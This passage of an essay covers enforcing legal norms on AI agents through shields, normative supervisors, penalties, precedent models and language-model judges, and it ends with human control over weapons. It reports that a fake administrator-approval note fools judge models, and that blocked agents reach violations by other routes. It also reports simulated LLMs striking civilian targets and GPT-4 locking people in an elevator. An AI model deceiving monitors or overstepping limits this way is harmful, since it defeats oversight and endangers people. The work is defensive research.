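| Driving straight on | 1 | Must not proceed |
| Turning right safely | 1, 2 | May turn |
| Turning right safely, with a sign that bans it | 1, 2, 3 | Must not turn |

An ordinary formula could express the same thing by listing all the exceptions inside the prohibition, so defeasible logic doesn't let a shield enforce more norms. It does make the norms easier to maintain, because the encoder can add an exception as a new rule without changing the old ones. It also forces the encoder to rank exceptions explicitly, whereas the ranking in the rehabilitation robot's "unless" clauses depended on how the programmers read them.

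Forgetting to rank two rules can be dangerous. If one sign requires drivers to keep left, another requires them to keep right, and neither rule has priority, the logic derives neither duty. A shield that blocks only what it can prove unlawful would then let the car pass on either side. Dutch law ranks temporary signs above permanent ones, but whoever encodes the law has to find and enter every such ranking. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), Alcaraz's doctoral thesis on norm-following agents, suggests that finding the reasons that suspend a norm, and the further reasons that restore it, may be harder than writing down the norm itself.

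### When the agent has already broken a rule

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises because someone has broken another duty. For example, a driver must not enter a junction when the road beyond it is full, and a driver who does must leave the junction at the first opportunity.

Suppose a car with a shield skids into a blocked junction. If the shield's specification is "never be in a blocked junction", the car can no longer satisfy it, and the guarantee no longer covers anything the car does. A shield that blocks every action it classifies as a violation might then block both driving out and waiting, which would leave the car in the junction, where it does the most harm.

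Designers usually write shield specifications in linear temporal logic, a common form of the temporal logic that researchers have used for traffic rules. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni examined how well this logic can express norms, and first proved that no formula in it can represent a duty itself. Suppose a formula were true of exactly the courses of events that comply with a duty to stop. Its negation would mean that there is no duty to stop. Nobody can violate the absence of a duty, so every course of events complies with it and makes the negation true. A car that stopped would therefore make both the formula and its negation true, which is impossible.

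This matters less for a shield, which needs only a description of compliant behaviour, such as "whenever the light is red, the car is stationary". Neufeld and colleagues give an algorithm that generates such descriptions from defeasible rules, accounting for exceptions and priorities. It goes through every combination of basic facts, so its running time grows exponentially with their number, but it runs only once, before training.

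Contrary-to-duty obligations cause more serious trouble. If the specification demands full compliance, the duty to clear the junction adds nothing, since a car that never wrongly enters the junction never has to clear it. The alternative is weak compliance, which accepts a breach as long as the agent then fulfils the resulting duty. But that lets the car enter a blocked junction at any time despite the ban, provided it clears the junction afterwards. Weak compliance may suit a contract that lets a customer pay late with interest, but not the standard example in the literature, which forbids killing and adds that anyone who does kill must do so gently.

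The researchers illustrated this with a simple computer game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore in a forest and carries them to market. The merchant must stay out of areas where bandits attack, but if it is in one, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. It has to cross one dangerous area to reach the market but can avoid the other. Full compliance meant the merchant could never leave home, while the most profitable route under weak compliance went through both areas, including the one it could have avoided. The researchers worked out these routes by hand because the software for building the shields wasn't ready, but the game is so small that this hardly weakens the result.

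### Choosing the least bad action

The desired behaviour came from a different component, the normative supervisor, which Neufeld and three colleagues had introduced in 2021. It is similar to a pre-shield and works as follows:

1. It translates the current situation into literals, which are simple statements such as "the car is in the junction" or their negations.
2. It combines them with the norms, written as defeasible rules.
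3. A theorem prover derives the duties that hold in this situation.
4. The supervisor removes every action that would violate one of them.
5. If no action is left, it scores each one by how much of the set of norms it would violate, and allows only those with the lowest score.

If the car in the junction waits, it breaks both the ban on being there and the duty to clear the junction. Driving out breaks only the ban, so it is the only option the supervisor allows. In the forest, the merchant crossed the area it could not avoid, handed over its goods there, and stayed out of the other area.

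The fifth step is very useful, but a count of broken rules is a crude measure of wrongdoing. An action that breaks two parking rules scores worse than one that breaks the single rule against hitting pedestrians, unless the encoder adds priorities. The count also depends on drafting, since an encoder who writes one duty as three rules triples its weight without any change in the law.

The supervisor also checks only the current step. It may let a car turn into a one-way street that ends at a private road, where the car can only trespass or reverse illegally. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues avoid such traps, but they need a model of the environment. Without one, an agent can still learn from experience which situations to avoid, if training penalizes it for breaking a norm.

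### Penalties instead of blocks

In 2022, Neufeld had the supervisor run the theorem prover during training and penalize each action that broke a norm. The restraining bolt, named after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*, needs less computation. It attaches to each norm a small automaton that rewards or penalizes the learning agent whenever it detects a certain pattern of events.

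The original restraining bolt, from 2019, rewarded agents for satisfying a specification. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan show in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024) why this works badly for norms. A merchant agent that is forbidden to take wood complies at every step when it takes none, so it can earn points by delaying. In one small example, no reward worked, because it had to be above about 103 points to make obeying more attractive than taking the wood, and below about 60 to stop the merchant from lingering among bandits to collect more rewards.

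Their normative restraining bolts penalize violations instead. For a duty with a deadline, the automaton looks for this pattern:

*the duty arises, and the required action does not happen before the deadline.*

For the duty to care for the wounded, the agent would lose points whenever an hour passed after an attack without treatment. It could learn to send help in time, which a shield that only blocks actions can't make it do.

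Penalties also handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that arise after a breach, because penalties add up. The merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 more if it was attacked there and didn't hand over its goods. Its total penalty was therefore 0 for staying out, 5 for entering and handing over its goods, and 125 for entering and fighting. After 5,000 training games, the merchant handed over its goods in the dangerous area it had to cross and stayed out of the one it could avoid. The automaton had to reset after each violation. Otherwise, once the merchant had broken the rule, it would have been no worse off for entering the avoidable area. An exception works by cancelling a penalty. The merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got them back if it had none yet, and it learned to take wood exactly once.

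*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) extended the method to agents that use neural networks and tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man. Without norms, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. When eating ghosts carried a penalty, the best agents ate one about every 200 games. They still won 89% of their games, but their average score fell from about 1,500 to 840.

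The researchers then added a conflicting duty to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, and gave it priority. Agents trained with one learning algorithm missed this deadline in only 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game on average, close to the single ghost the duty required. Agents trained with another algorithm missed it in 41% of games and won only 18%. Another set of norms also required the agent to give up a turn after eating a ghost. The better agents broke this contrary-to-duty obligation about once in 300 games. But when the agents had to learn from images, training failed on the conflicting norms because the penalty for missing the deadline came too long after the choices that caused it.

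These are good results for a learned policy, but they do not guarantee compliance. A correct shield, if one exists for this maze, would reduce the rate from one ghost every 200 games to zero. A penalty does not stop the agent at the moment of the violation, and a test can only estimate how often violations will happen under similar conditions. Alcaraz warns that learning by trial and error gives no guarantee of exactly what the agent has learned. Agents can also learn to create the conditions under which a norm no longer applies.

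Someone also has to set the penalties. Neufeld and colleagues found the merchant's penalties by trial and error in 2024. A year later they published an algorithm that calculates the smallest penalties needed to enforce a strict order of priority, but it needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for just two norms. Strict priority also has a worse defect. In their example, a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage if staying there carried no risk of a collision, because every trip carries some. In the Pac-Man experiments they therefore searched for penalties with a softer measure, which gave each rank of norm ten times the weight of the rank below, so that a large enough improvement on a minor norm could outweigh a slight deterioration on a major one. The factor of ten worked well in the game, but in traffic it would determine how many blocked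 junctions are as bad as one collision.

A designer can combine the two methods. Training with penalties would teach a car to keep out of junctions it might not be able to leave. A supervisor would still check each manoeuvre and, if the car got stuck in a junction anyway, allow only manoeuvres that would get it out. But a company that rents its agent from another firm may be unable to train it. That company would have to rely on the supervisor alone and write down in advance which breaches are worse than others.

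## Borderline cases: earlier decisions and language models as judges

Ranking exceptions and breaches doesn't help when nobody knows whether an open-textured predicate holds. Instead of defining the predicate in advance, a designer can compare each new case with cases already decided, or have a language model read the norm in ordinary language and judge whether it applies. In a borderline case, the earlier decisions may yield no answer, while a language model that has to choose between yes and no will usually choose one.

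### How one decision binds the next

The philosopher John Horty, whose deontic logic came up in connection with traffic rules, has also developed a formal model of precedent. It describes each case by its factors, which are facts that count for one side or the other. An earlier decision binds any new case that is at least as strong for the side that won. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) expresses this as a pair of conditions. Let *F*⁺ be the factors that favour the outcome of an earlier case *s*, and *F*⁻ the factors that oppose it. A new case *t* must have the same outcome if

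*s* ∩ *F*⁺ ⊆ *t* ∩ *F*⁺ and *t* ∩ *F*⁻ ⊆ *s* ∩ *F*⁻.

In words, the new case has every favourable factor the old one had and no unfavourable factor the old one lacked. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*.

Suppose the company with the purchasing agent scraps its list of permitted purchases and has its finance director decide what counts as a business need. Two factors favour a purchase: the item replaces something broken, and a contract requires it. Two count against it: the company has a spare, and a cheaper item would do. So far, the director has approved a laptop to replace a broken one, although a cheaper laptop would have done, and refused a printer to replace a broken one, because there was a spare. The agent now proposes three more purchases.

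| Proposal | For | Against | Is it a business need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Replaces a broken one, contract requires it | Cheaper one would do | Required: at least as strong as the laptop |
| Monitor | Replaces a broken one | Spare exists, cheaper one would do | Excluded: no stronger than the printer |
| Projector | Contract requires it | Spare exists | Unsettled: neither decision covers it |

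Four factors can occur in 16 combinations. The director's two decisions require a "yes" for four combinations and a "no" for another four, and leave eight unsettled. If she approves the projector, that decision will settle three of the eight.

Her reasons can settle more cases than her verdicts alone. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out Horty's fuller version, in which the record of a case includes the factors that the judge considered sufficient for the outcome. Suppose the director had instead approved a scanner because it replaced a broken one, because a contract required it, or for both reasons, even though there was a spare. Her verdict alone would not settle the request for the projector, which replaces nothing. But if her stated reason was the contract, she has ranked a contract above a spare, and consistency requires her to approve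 the projector too.

This way of reasoning is especially attractive for proportionality because it does not require converting civilian deaths into military advantage. Suppose a court has held that five expected civilian deaths were not excessive for destroying a fuel depot, and that 40 were excessive for a depot of the same value. For a third depot of that value, three expected deaths would not be excessive, 60 would be, and 20 would be unsettled. Reaching these conclusions only requires comparing the number of deaths across depots of equal value. The method does need enough decided cases, though, and targets whose value people can rank.

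### A core made of decisions

The three verdicts closely resemble Hart's core and penumbra. Required cases fall plainly under the term, excluded cases fall plainly outside it, and unsettled cases lie in the penumbra. But Hart's core consists of standard instances that nobody doubts, while Horty's consists of whatever follows from authoritative decisions. The shield must therefore follow a hasty approval by the finance director just as it would a careful one. The penumbra also shrinks with every consistent decision that covers a new combination of factors.

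The boundary between settled and unsettled cases is exact only for a given list of factors. If nobody has listed "serves as a memorial", Fuller's truck has the same factors as any truck a court has already kept out of the park. The model then classifies the memorial as a settled case, and the shield blocks it without indicating any uncertainty, just as Hart's three-feature test did.

The factors themselves can also be open-textured. *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (Canavotto and Horty, 2023) distinguishes base-level factors, whose application nobody disputes, from abstract factors, whose application people may dispute. People could dispute whether "replaces something broken" applies when an agent proposes to replace a laptop that works but takes ten minutes to start, even though the factor looks base-level.

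Even undisputed factors can produce different verdicts depending on how the encoder groups them. In an example from Canavotto and Horty, Emma folded her clothes but was inattentive at school. Her mother lets her have ice cream, reasoning that good behaviour at home outweighs misbehaviour at school. Her brother Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asks their father for ice cream. If the record includes the intermediate factors "behaved at home" and "misbehaved at school", the two cases are alike and the father has to agree. If it contains only the basic facts, folding clothes and making a bed are unrelated factors, and he is free to refuse. Canavotto and Horty also construct a case in which the earlier decision is binding only if the record leaves out the intermediate factors.

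Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, objects that only the basic facts and the issues named in the law should bind later decisions, because knowledge engineers invented the intermediate factors in earlier legal software. Canavotto and Horty accept that this may be true of those programs. But in the ice cream case, the mother gave "behaved at home" as her reason, so leaving it out would misreport her decision. A shield should probably include an intermediate factor only if the person who decided the case relied on it.

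Decisions may also conflict. Suppose a deputy refuses a laptop that replaces a broken one, although there is no spare and no cheaper model would do. If the agent then proposes another laptop like the first, the director's decision requires approval and the deputy's requires refusal. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) discusses a case in which two precedents conflict in this way. *When Precedents Clash* adds the court that heard each case and the case's position in time to its record. With that information, a company could specify that the director's decisions prevail over the deputy's.

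### Letting a model read the law

A language model might notice the memorial, because it can read the sign at the park gate and a description of the truck even if no one has listed the relevant factors. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) build on this ability, arguing that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to break the law even for the people they serve. Many earlier scholars assumed that computers couldn't interpret open-textured law, so they expected programmers to hard-code a small, fixed set of rules. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that frontier models already reason about legal texts with some reliability. They expect future agents to find the applicable law, keep up with changes to it, and consult lawyers in hard cases.

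This would remove much of the work of encoding statutes. Nobody would have to translate the text, and a new judgment could affect the next decision without any code changes. O'Keefe and colleagues want the agent itself to obey the law. A shield would put the ability to apply the law in a separate judge model, which estimates whether a predicate holds. This separation is useful if the company doesn't trust its agent, but it offers less protection if the agent and the judge run on the same language model and share its mistakes.

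Law includes methods for interpreting rules as well as the rules themselves. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, show why a model may need such methods. They asked GPT-4 to operate an elevator under the writer Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a government order to stay indoors. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety. It later released them on the grounds that longer confinement might do more harm than good. Both decisions depend on how "harm" is interpreted, and the laws don't specify which interpretation to use.

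American courts limit this freedom by following earlier rulings, and higher courts review their decisions. Courts also use canons of construction, which are general guidelines for reading statutes, and may decline to apply a provision if no reasonable person could endorse the result. He et al. tested two comparable approaches on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One rewrote ambiguous rules until a panel of AI interpreters disagreed less about them. The other kept the rules unchanged and told the interpreters which method of interpretation to use.

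They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the panel judges that a response complies with a rule, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A panel of ten has an entropy of 1 when it splits five to five, 0.47 when it splits nine to one, and 0 when it is unanimous. Both devices reduced entropy significantly.

Consistency is valuable in a shield because a company can't plan around verdicts that change from day to day. But low entropy doesn't show that the panel is right. He and colleagues' interpreters might unanimously keep the memorial truck out of the park if they were instructed to follow the literal text, and unanimously let it in if they were instructed to follow the rule's purpose. Whoever writes the instruction settles the dispute between Hart and Fuller for every case the shield handles. The instruction can also prevent a split panel, which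 is one of the few signs that a case may be unsettled.

### One question in nine wordings

American judges often give a legal term its ordinary meaning. Kevin Newsom, a federal judge, asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether insurance covered a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that models can predict how people normally use words because they learn from a wide range of writing, from novels to comment threads.

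Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts, wording the question about each scenario in nine ways. Some wordings changed only the order of the options, from "yes or no" to "no or yes". Others asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed with a statement that the policyholder was covered. The models often reached different conclusions about the same scenario, and a slight change of wording could reverse the result. An earlier study had asked 1,338 Americans about the same scenarios. The models' answers correlated with theirs moderately at best, and only for some models and wordings.

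Fourteen of the models had open weights, and the other was GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Current models may be much more consistent, so the study is more useful as a test to repeat than as evidence about judge models in general. Before relying on a judge model, any company can run the test on its own borderline cases, wording each one nine ways.

A more important feature of the study for shields is that the human participants could answer "can't decide", while the models had to choose between two answers. Purushothama and colleagues had good reason to force a choice, since it let them compare the probabilities that the models assigned to each answer. But a shield designer who copies the format will get a verdict on every unsettled case, with nothing to distinguish it from a verdict on an easy one.

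Sensitivity to wording is also a security problem, because the agent, or someone who wants to misuse it, may write part of the text that the judge model reads. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray kept the forbidden tasks the same but added a short note to their descriptions, suggesting that an administrator had already approved them. At a fixed threshold, the share of violations missed rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judge models tested.

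### Knowing the law and choosing targets

A model that can explain a rule may still ignore it while pursuing a goal. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, six copies of one model each played a country for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy and strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians.

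| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two thirds | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one sixth | 0.9 | 14.8 |

The strikes also became more harmful over time. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty figure based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These figures allow comparisons between models but don't predict real deaths. Drinkall acknowledges that making half of the available actions strikes may have encouraged aggression.

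The civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp, and the list of actions labeled them as such. These strikes were clear violations of the law, and a simple shield could have blocked them all by checking the name of the target. A judge model would have to interpret the law for the dual-use strikes, which were far more common. Whether bombing a railway station is lawful depends on how the enemy is using it and how many people are inside, and the simulation didn't settle either question. So the experiment is good evidence that an agent needs a separate check, but it doesn't test how well a language model would perform that check.

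### What a fallible judge does to the guarantee

The guarantee that a shield is correct, including the one in Ray's theorem about safety properties, assumes that every predicate is accurate. A judge model can miss a violation or wrongly block an action that complies. A stricter threshold reduces misses but causes more wrongful blocks. Ray proves that, for a given population of cases, the smallest achievable share of wrongful blocks depends only on *I*, the information available before the decision, and β, the share of violations that the company will tolerate missing. A more sophisticated rule or a committee of judge models therefore cannot improve on that minimum if it has the same information.

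The best rule ranks cases by their likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a given appearance occurs among violations than among compliant actions. Suppose a purchase can look low-, medium- or high-risk on its invoice:

| Appearance | Share of violations | Share of compliant purchases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Medium-risk | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Low-risk | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

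The shield should block high-risk purchases first, then medium-risk ones, and low-risk ones last. If it blocks the first two groups, it misses 10% of violations and wrongly blocks 20% of compliant purchases. To cut misses to 5%, it would also have to block half of the low-risk purchases at random, which would raise wrongful blocks to 60% of compliant purchases, and to catch every violation it would have to block every purchase.

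More information can improve the trade-off. Suppose the judge model can also check whether the supplier is registered. Low-risk purchases include 10% of all violations and 80% of all compliant purchases, while low-risk purchases from unregistered suppliers include 8% of all violations and 4% of all compliant purchases. If the shield blocks this unregistered group as well as the medium- and high-risk purchases, it misses 2% of violations and wrongly blocks 24% of compliant purchases.

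Extra information helps only if the judge model can use it. Ray gave three small models 123 pairs of identical actions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from an untrusted source, such as a web page. No model could do better than chance from the action alone. When the source was included, the largest model gave the action from the untrusted source the higher risk score in almost every pair. The middle model did only slightly better than chance, and the smallest did no better than chance.

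Small error rates add up over a long run. If an agent proposes 1,000 purchases, each with a 1% chance of being a violation, and the judge model misses 5% of violations independently, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

A correct shield would reduce this to zero.

### Calibration

A judge model's risk score is not a reliable probability, so a threshold of 0.9 doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. Conformal calibration instead uses known violations to set the threshold. The designer collects *n* violations, has the judge model score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share τ of violations, the designer sets the threshold at the score in position (*n* + 1)τ, rounded down, and the shield blocks everything that scores at or above it.

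With 99 known violations and a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new violation's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions before, between and after the known scores. The shield misses the violation only if its score falls into one of the first five positions, which has a probability of 5%. The method works even with a poor judge model, although the shield may then block many compliant actions.

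It also needs enough examples. With 17 known violations, the position is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. No score is then low enough to serve as the threshold, so the shield has to block everything. In Ray's main test, 23 judge models scored 97 legitimate and 35 malicious tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. Each calibration used only half of the malicious tasks, so at a target of 5% every judge model blocked everything. At a target of 10%, one of the better performers, Google's Gemma 2 9B, missed about 1% of the malicious tasks and blocked 78% of the legitimate ones.

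These judge models saw only a line or two of instructions. On a separate set of 60 complete tool calls, a model of similar size met the 10% target while wrongly blocking only 3%. The rate of wrongful blocking after calibration therefore varies widely with the cases and the information supplied, so a company has to measure it on its own cases.

Calibration assumes that known and future violations are exchangeable, as if both were drawn from the same pool in random order. The false note about an administrator's approval breaks this assumption because the calibration examples contained no such notes. Ray shows that a designer can compensate by setting a stricter target, but only after establishing how much damage an attacker could do.

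A shield can also change which actions it has to judge, because an agent that cannot carry out one action will try another. When Ray put a judge model in front of a working agent, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the judge model blocked 78% of the agent's actions. In a second, paired experiment, 34 attacks succeeded only without the shield and five succeeded only with it. In those five, blocking one action led the agent to take others that ended in a violation. Testing the judge model on recorded actions would not have revealed this effect.

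### Labels for cases that nobody has decided

All these figures rest on the assumption that someone knows which actions are violations. That is reasonable for malicious instructions in a benchmark, but an unsettled case has no correct label. In the town with 20 fighters and 30 supply carriers, the detection rate depended on whether the carriers counted as lawful targets. Testers can avoid this by leaving out unsettled cases, but the resulting figure doesn't measure performance on the cases for which the designer wanted a judge model.

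Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, calls this kind of problem equivocality, the organizational theorist Karl Weick's term for conflicting interpretations of the same information. Li argues that AI can't help and that only people can resolve it, by negotiating what the situation means. This seems too pessimistic, because a language model could set out the competing interpretations, find decisions that support each, and identify the facts the disagreement depends on, though it couldn't make one of the interpretations the correct label.

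One reply is that the label can be whatever a court or a panel of experts would decide. Lawyers already advise clients by predicting judgments, and people accept that these predictions are about something real. A panel's answers are facts, so a designer can measure how often a judge model agrees with them and calibrate the model accordingly.

This works well for the purchasing agent because the finance director has the authority to say what the company means by "business need" and can answer the same day. Her answer settles the case, so a judge model that disagrees with her is wrong about the company's rule.

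It works less well where the members of a panel disagree and none of them has the last word. Suppose 60% of qualified lawyers think that carrying supplies to fighters is direct participation in hostilities, and an army asks three of them at random. The probability that the majority will call it direct participation is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 65%.

A second panel of three would reach the same verdict as the first only 54% of the time. A judge model that predicted the first panel's verdicts perfectly would therefore match the second panel's only slightly more often than chance. If 90% of the lawyers shared one view, two panels would agree about 95% of the time, so panels are most reliable when lawyers already largely agree, which is when panels are least needed. Ray cites recent work that found only moderate agreement among people who label the risks of agents' actions, and experts on proportionality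 were far from agreement.

A panel of 101 lawyers would be more stable, with the majority falling on the same side about 98% of the time. But the result would still depend on which lawyers were eligible, and the army that wants to attack the carriers would probably choose those lawyers. No panel that an army can consult before a strike has the authority to settle the treaty's meaning for both sides. Its verdict may be a sound basis for the army's own rules of engagement, but a test report should then call the figure "agreement with our panel" rather than "accuracy".

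Courts have the authority that panels lack, but they have usually not ruled on the case in question. A judge model trained on their past decisions is calibrated on the kinds of case courts have already decided. The payment in computing credits is unsettled because it differs from those cases. Exchangeability, the assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, is therefore least plausible for unsettled cases, where the prediction matters most.

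A designer can avoid part of this problem by giving the judge model a narrower job. The model could answer only factual questions, such as whether the old item is broken and whether there is a spare, and Horty's rule would then decide whether the purchase is a business need. People can label most answers to these questions correctly, so error rates and calibration become meaningful again, and the rule can return "unsettled" without requiring the model to report uncertainty. The designer could also have the model report anything unusual that is missing from the list of factors, which might catch cases like the memorial truck.

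Misreading a factor can still change the verdict. If the judge model reads each of four factors correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right only 81% of the time. Suppose the director has decided only the laptop and printer cases, and the agent proposes buying a microscope. The microscope would replace a broken one and a contract requires it, but there is a spare in the cupboard. The two earlier decisions do not settle this case. If the judge model overlooks the spare, however, the case appears stronger than the laptop case, and the shield approves the purchase without asking the director.

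## Decisions that remain with people

If a shield can't determine whether a microscope is a business need, it can refer the question to the finance director. The director then controls only that one purchase, though most people would say that a human is in control. Somebody else may have decided what "business need" means, how high the judge model's confidence must be before it approves anything, and who may rewrite the rules. If the purchase is unlawful, somebody has to answer for it. Debates about "human control", especially over weapons, tend to treat these decisions as one. People have different reasons for keeping each decision, and better software would remove only some of those reasons.

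### Five decisions

The simplest reason to leave a decision with people is that they currently decide better than software does. Sometimes the law also requires a person to decide. Legitimacy matters when a decision binds others, who may object that whoever made it had no authority over them. Moral responsibility matters when somebody must be able to explain the result, take the blame and make amends. Only the first reason weakens as systems improve. Lawmakers may drop a legal requirement because systems have improved, but until they do, it applies no matter how good a system is.

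| Decision | What software can contribute | Main reasons to keep it with people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the interpretation | Set out rival readings and their consequences | Legitimacy; for weapons, also law |
| Setting thresholds and weights | Calculate the errors each value would cause | Legitimacy |
| Deciding an unsettled case | Find similar decisions and missing facts | Competence for purchases; law and moral responsibility for attacks |
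| Changing the specification | Notice that the law or the facts have changed | Legitimacy |
| Answering for the result | Preserve the record | Moral responsibility and law |

A language model may soon explain the arguments about civilians who carry supplies to fighters better than most military lawyers can. But skill in legal argument doesn't give anyone the authority to choose which reading of the treaty an army applies, and that choice determines who may be killed in every later strike. The army's own lawyers can't settle the treaty's meaning for the enemy either, but they act for a state that other states can hold to its obligations.

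Setting a threshold raises the same problem. Suppose a looser threshold would spare a company 40 wrongful blocks a day but let through one more unlawful purchase. Software can calculate this trade-off, but whether it is a good one depends on who bears each kind of error. If the company bears both, its managers may choose the threshold. If the unlawful purchases harm somebody else, that person can reasonably object that the managers gave too much weight to their own convenience. The same objection applies to *p*, the permitted ratio of civilian harm to military advantage.

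Competence matters most in deciding unsettled cases. If a model proved as good as the finance director at judging small purchases, she could authorize it to decide them, and nobody would have much reason to object, because the authority was hers to delegate.

One objection from human rights law is specific to killing. In a 2018 general comment on the right to life, which the Israeli law professor Yuval Shany helped to draft, the UN Human Rights Committee was concerned about autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". It thought states should not develop or use them unless someone had established that their use would respect the right to life. Shany later explored a broader right in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision Under International Human Rights Law* (2023). If such a right exists, even a fighter whom a machine has classified correctly can complain that no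 person considered whether to kill them.

One reply is that artillery crews rarely consider individual victims, and that a weapon that killed fewer civilians would protect the right to life better than a compassionate soldier with poor aim. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects machines to make more mistakes, but a weaker one to the claim that a person is owed a human decision, because that claim doesn't depend on the number of mistakes.

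Changing the specification changes the agent's limits, even when it looks like routine maintenance. If a court decides that prepaid computing credits are payments, software can read the judgment and draft an amendment within minutes. But if the software can also put the amendment into force, its interpretation of the judgment determines those limits. A company might let software tighten a rule immediately but require a person's approval to loosen it. That works for purchases, but a tighter rule can also do harm when the agent has a duty to act.

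Answering for the result differs from the other four because even a machine that performed perfectly couldn't do it. A company also can't make someone responsible just by putting their name on a form. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. An officer can answer for a strike only if they had the information, time and power to stop it.

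### How much judgement the law requires

The ICRC's position paper allows machines to carry out "certain technical tasks", but holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. Nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active, so the commander has to determine this beforehand for every strike the weapon might make in its area and period of operation.

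A commander can think through most of what could happen if the weapon may attack only naval radars in a closed stretch of sea for half an hour. But if it may attack any vehicle carrying military supplies through a town for a whole day, the commander would have to judge vehicles that have not yet been loaded. The ICRC therefore considers the assessment possible only under strict limits on the weapon's targets and surroundings. A shield could enforce those limits, but on this view its result for *lawfulTarget* could never replace the commander's judgement.

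States leave somewhat more room for software, according to *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report that draws on submissions to the UN and a workshop with 27 legal experts. States seem to agree that no existing rule prevents people from using autonomous functions to "support, inform and implement" parts of the judgements that distinction, proportionality and precautions require. They also widely agree that there is a limit to such use, but not on where it lies.

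The workshop participants gave four grounds for limiting reliance on machines. First, some rules are addressed specifically to humans, such as the duties of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Second, accountability can't pass to a machine. Third, some rules require judgements about context that nobody can translate into technical indicators. Fourth, unlimited reliance on machines would breach the Martens Clause, a long-standing treaty provision that invokes the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Better software could weaken only the third argument, and only to the extent that the difficulty comes from poor software rather than the open texture of the words.

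American policy is more flexible. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (ASDNews, 2023) reports that the directive is meant to ensure that the people in charge of a weapon use "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they apply force. There is a good case for flexibility, since a ship under missile attack has no time for someone to approve each defensive shot, whereas staff officers may have days to consider a strike on a headquarters. But "appropriate" is as open-textured as "excessive", so whoever approves a weapon also decides how much judgement is enough.

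The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*. The president signed the memorandum in June 2026, but the government had not published a new version of the directive by late September, according to 谭's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve.

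People can also exercise judgement long before an attack. In the approach of Zurek and colleagues, which tests each attack against explicit legal conditions, people exercise much of their judgement earlier, when they design the system and decide whether to deploy it. In a related proposal, *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality* (2023), the philosopher Maciej Zając divides a proportionality assessment into an estimate of civilian harm, an estimate of military advantage, and a judgement about whether the harm is excessive. Software can make the first estimate during the battle, while people settle the rest beforehand by giving each type of enemy equipment a "price tag", the amount of civilian harm they would accept to destroy it. Zając thinks that this method, together with attacks planned by commanders and operations away from civilians, would cover most of the main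 tasks of conventional warfare.

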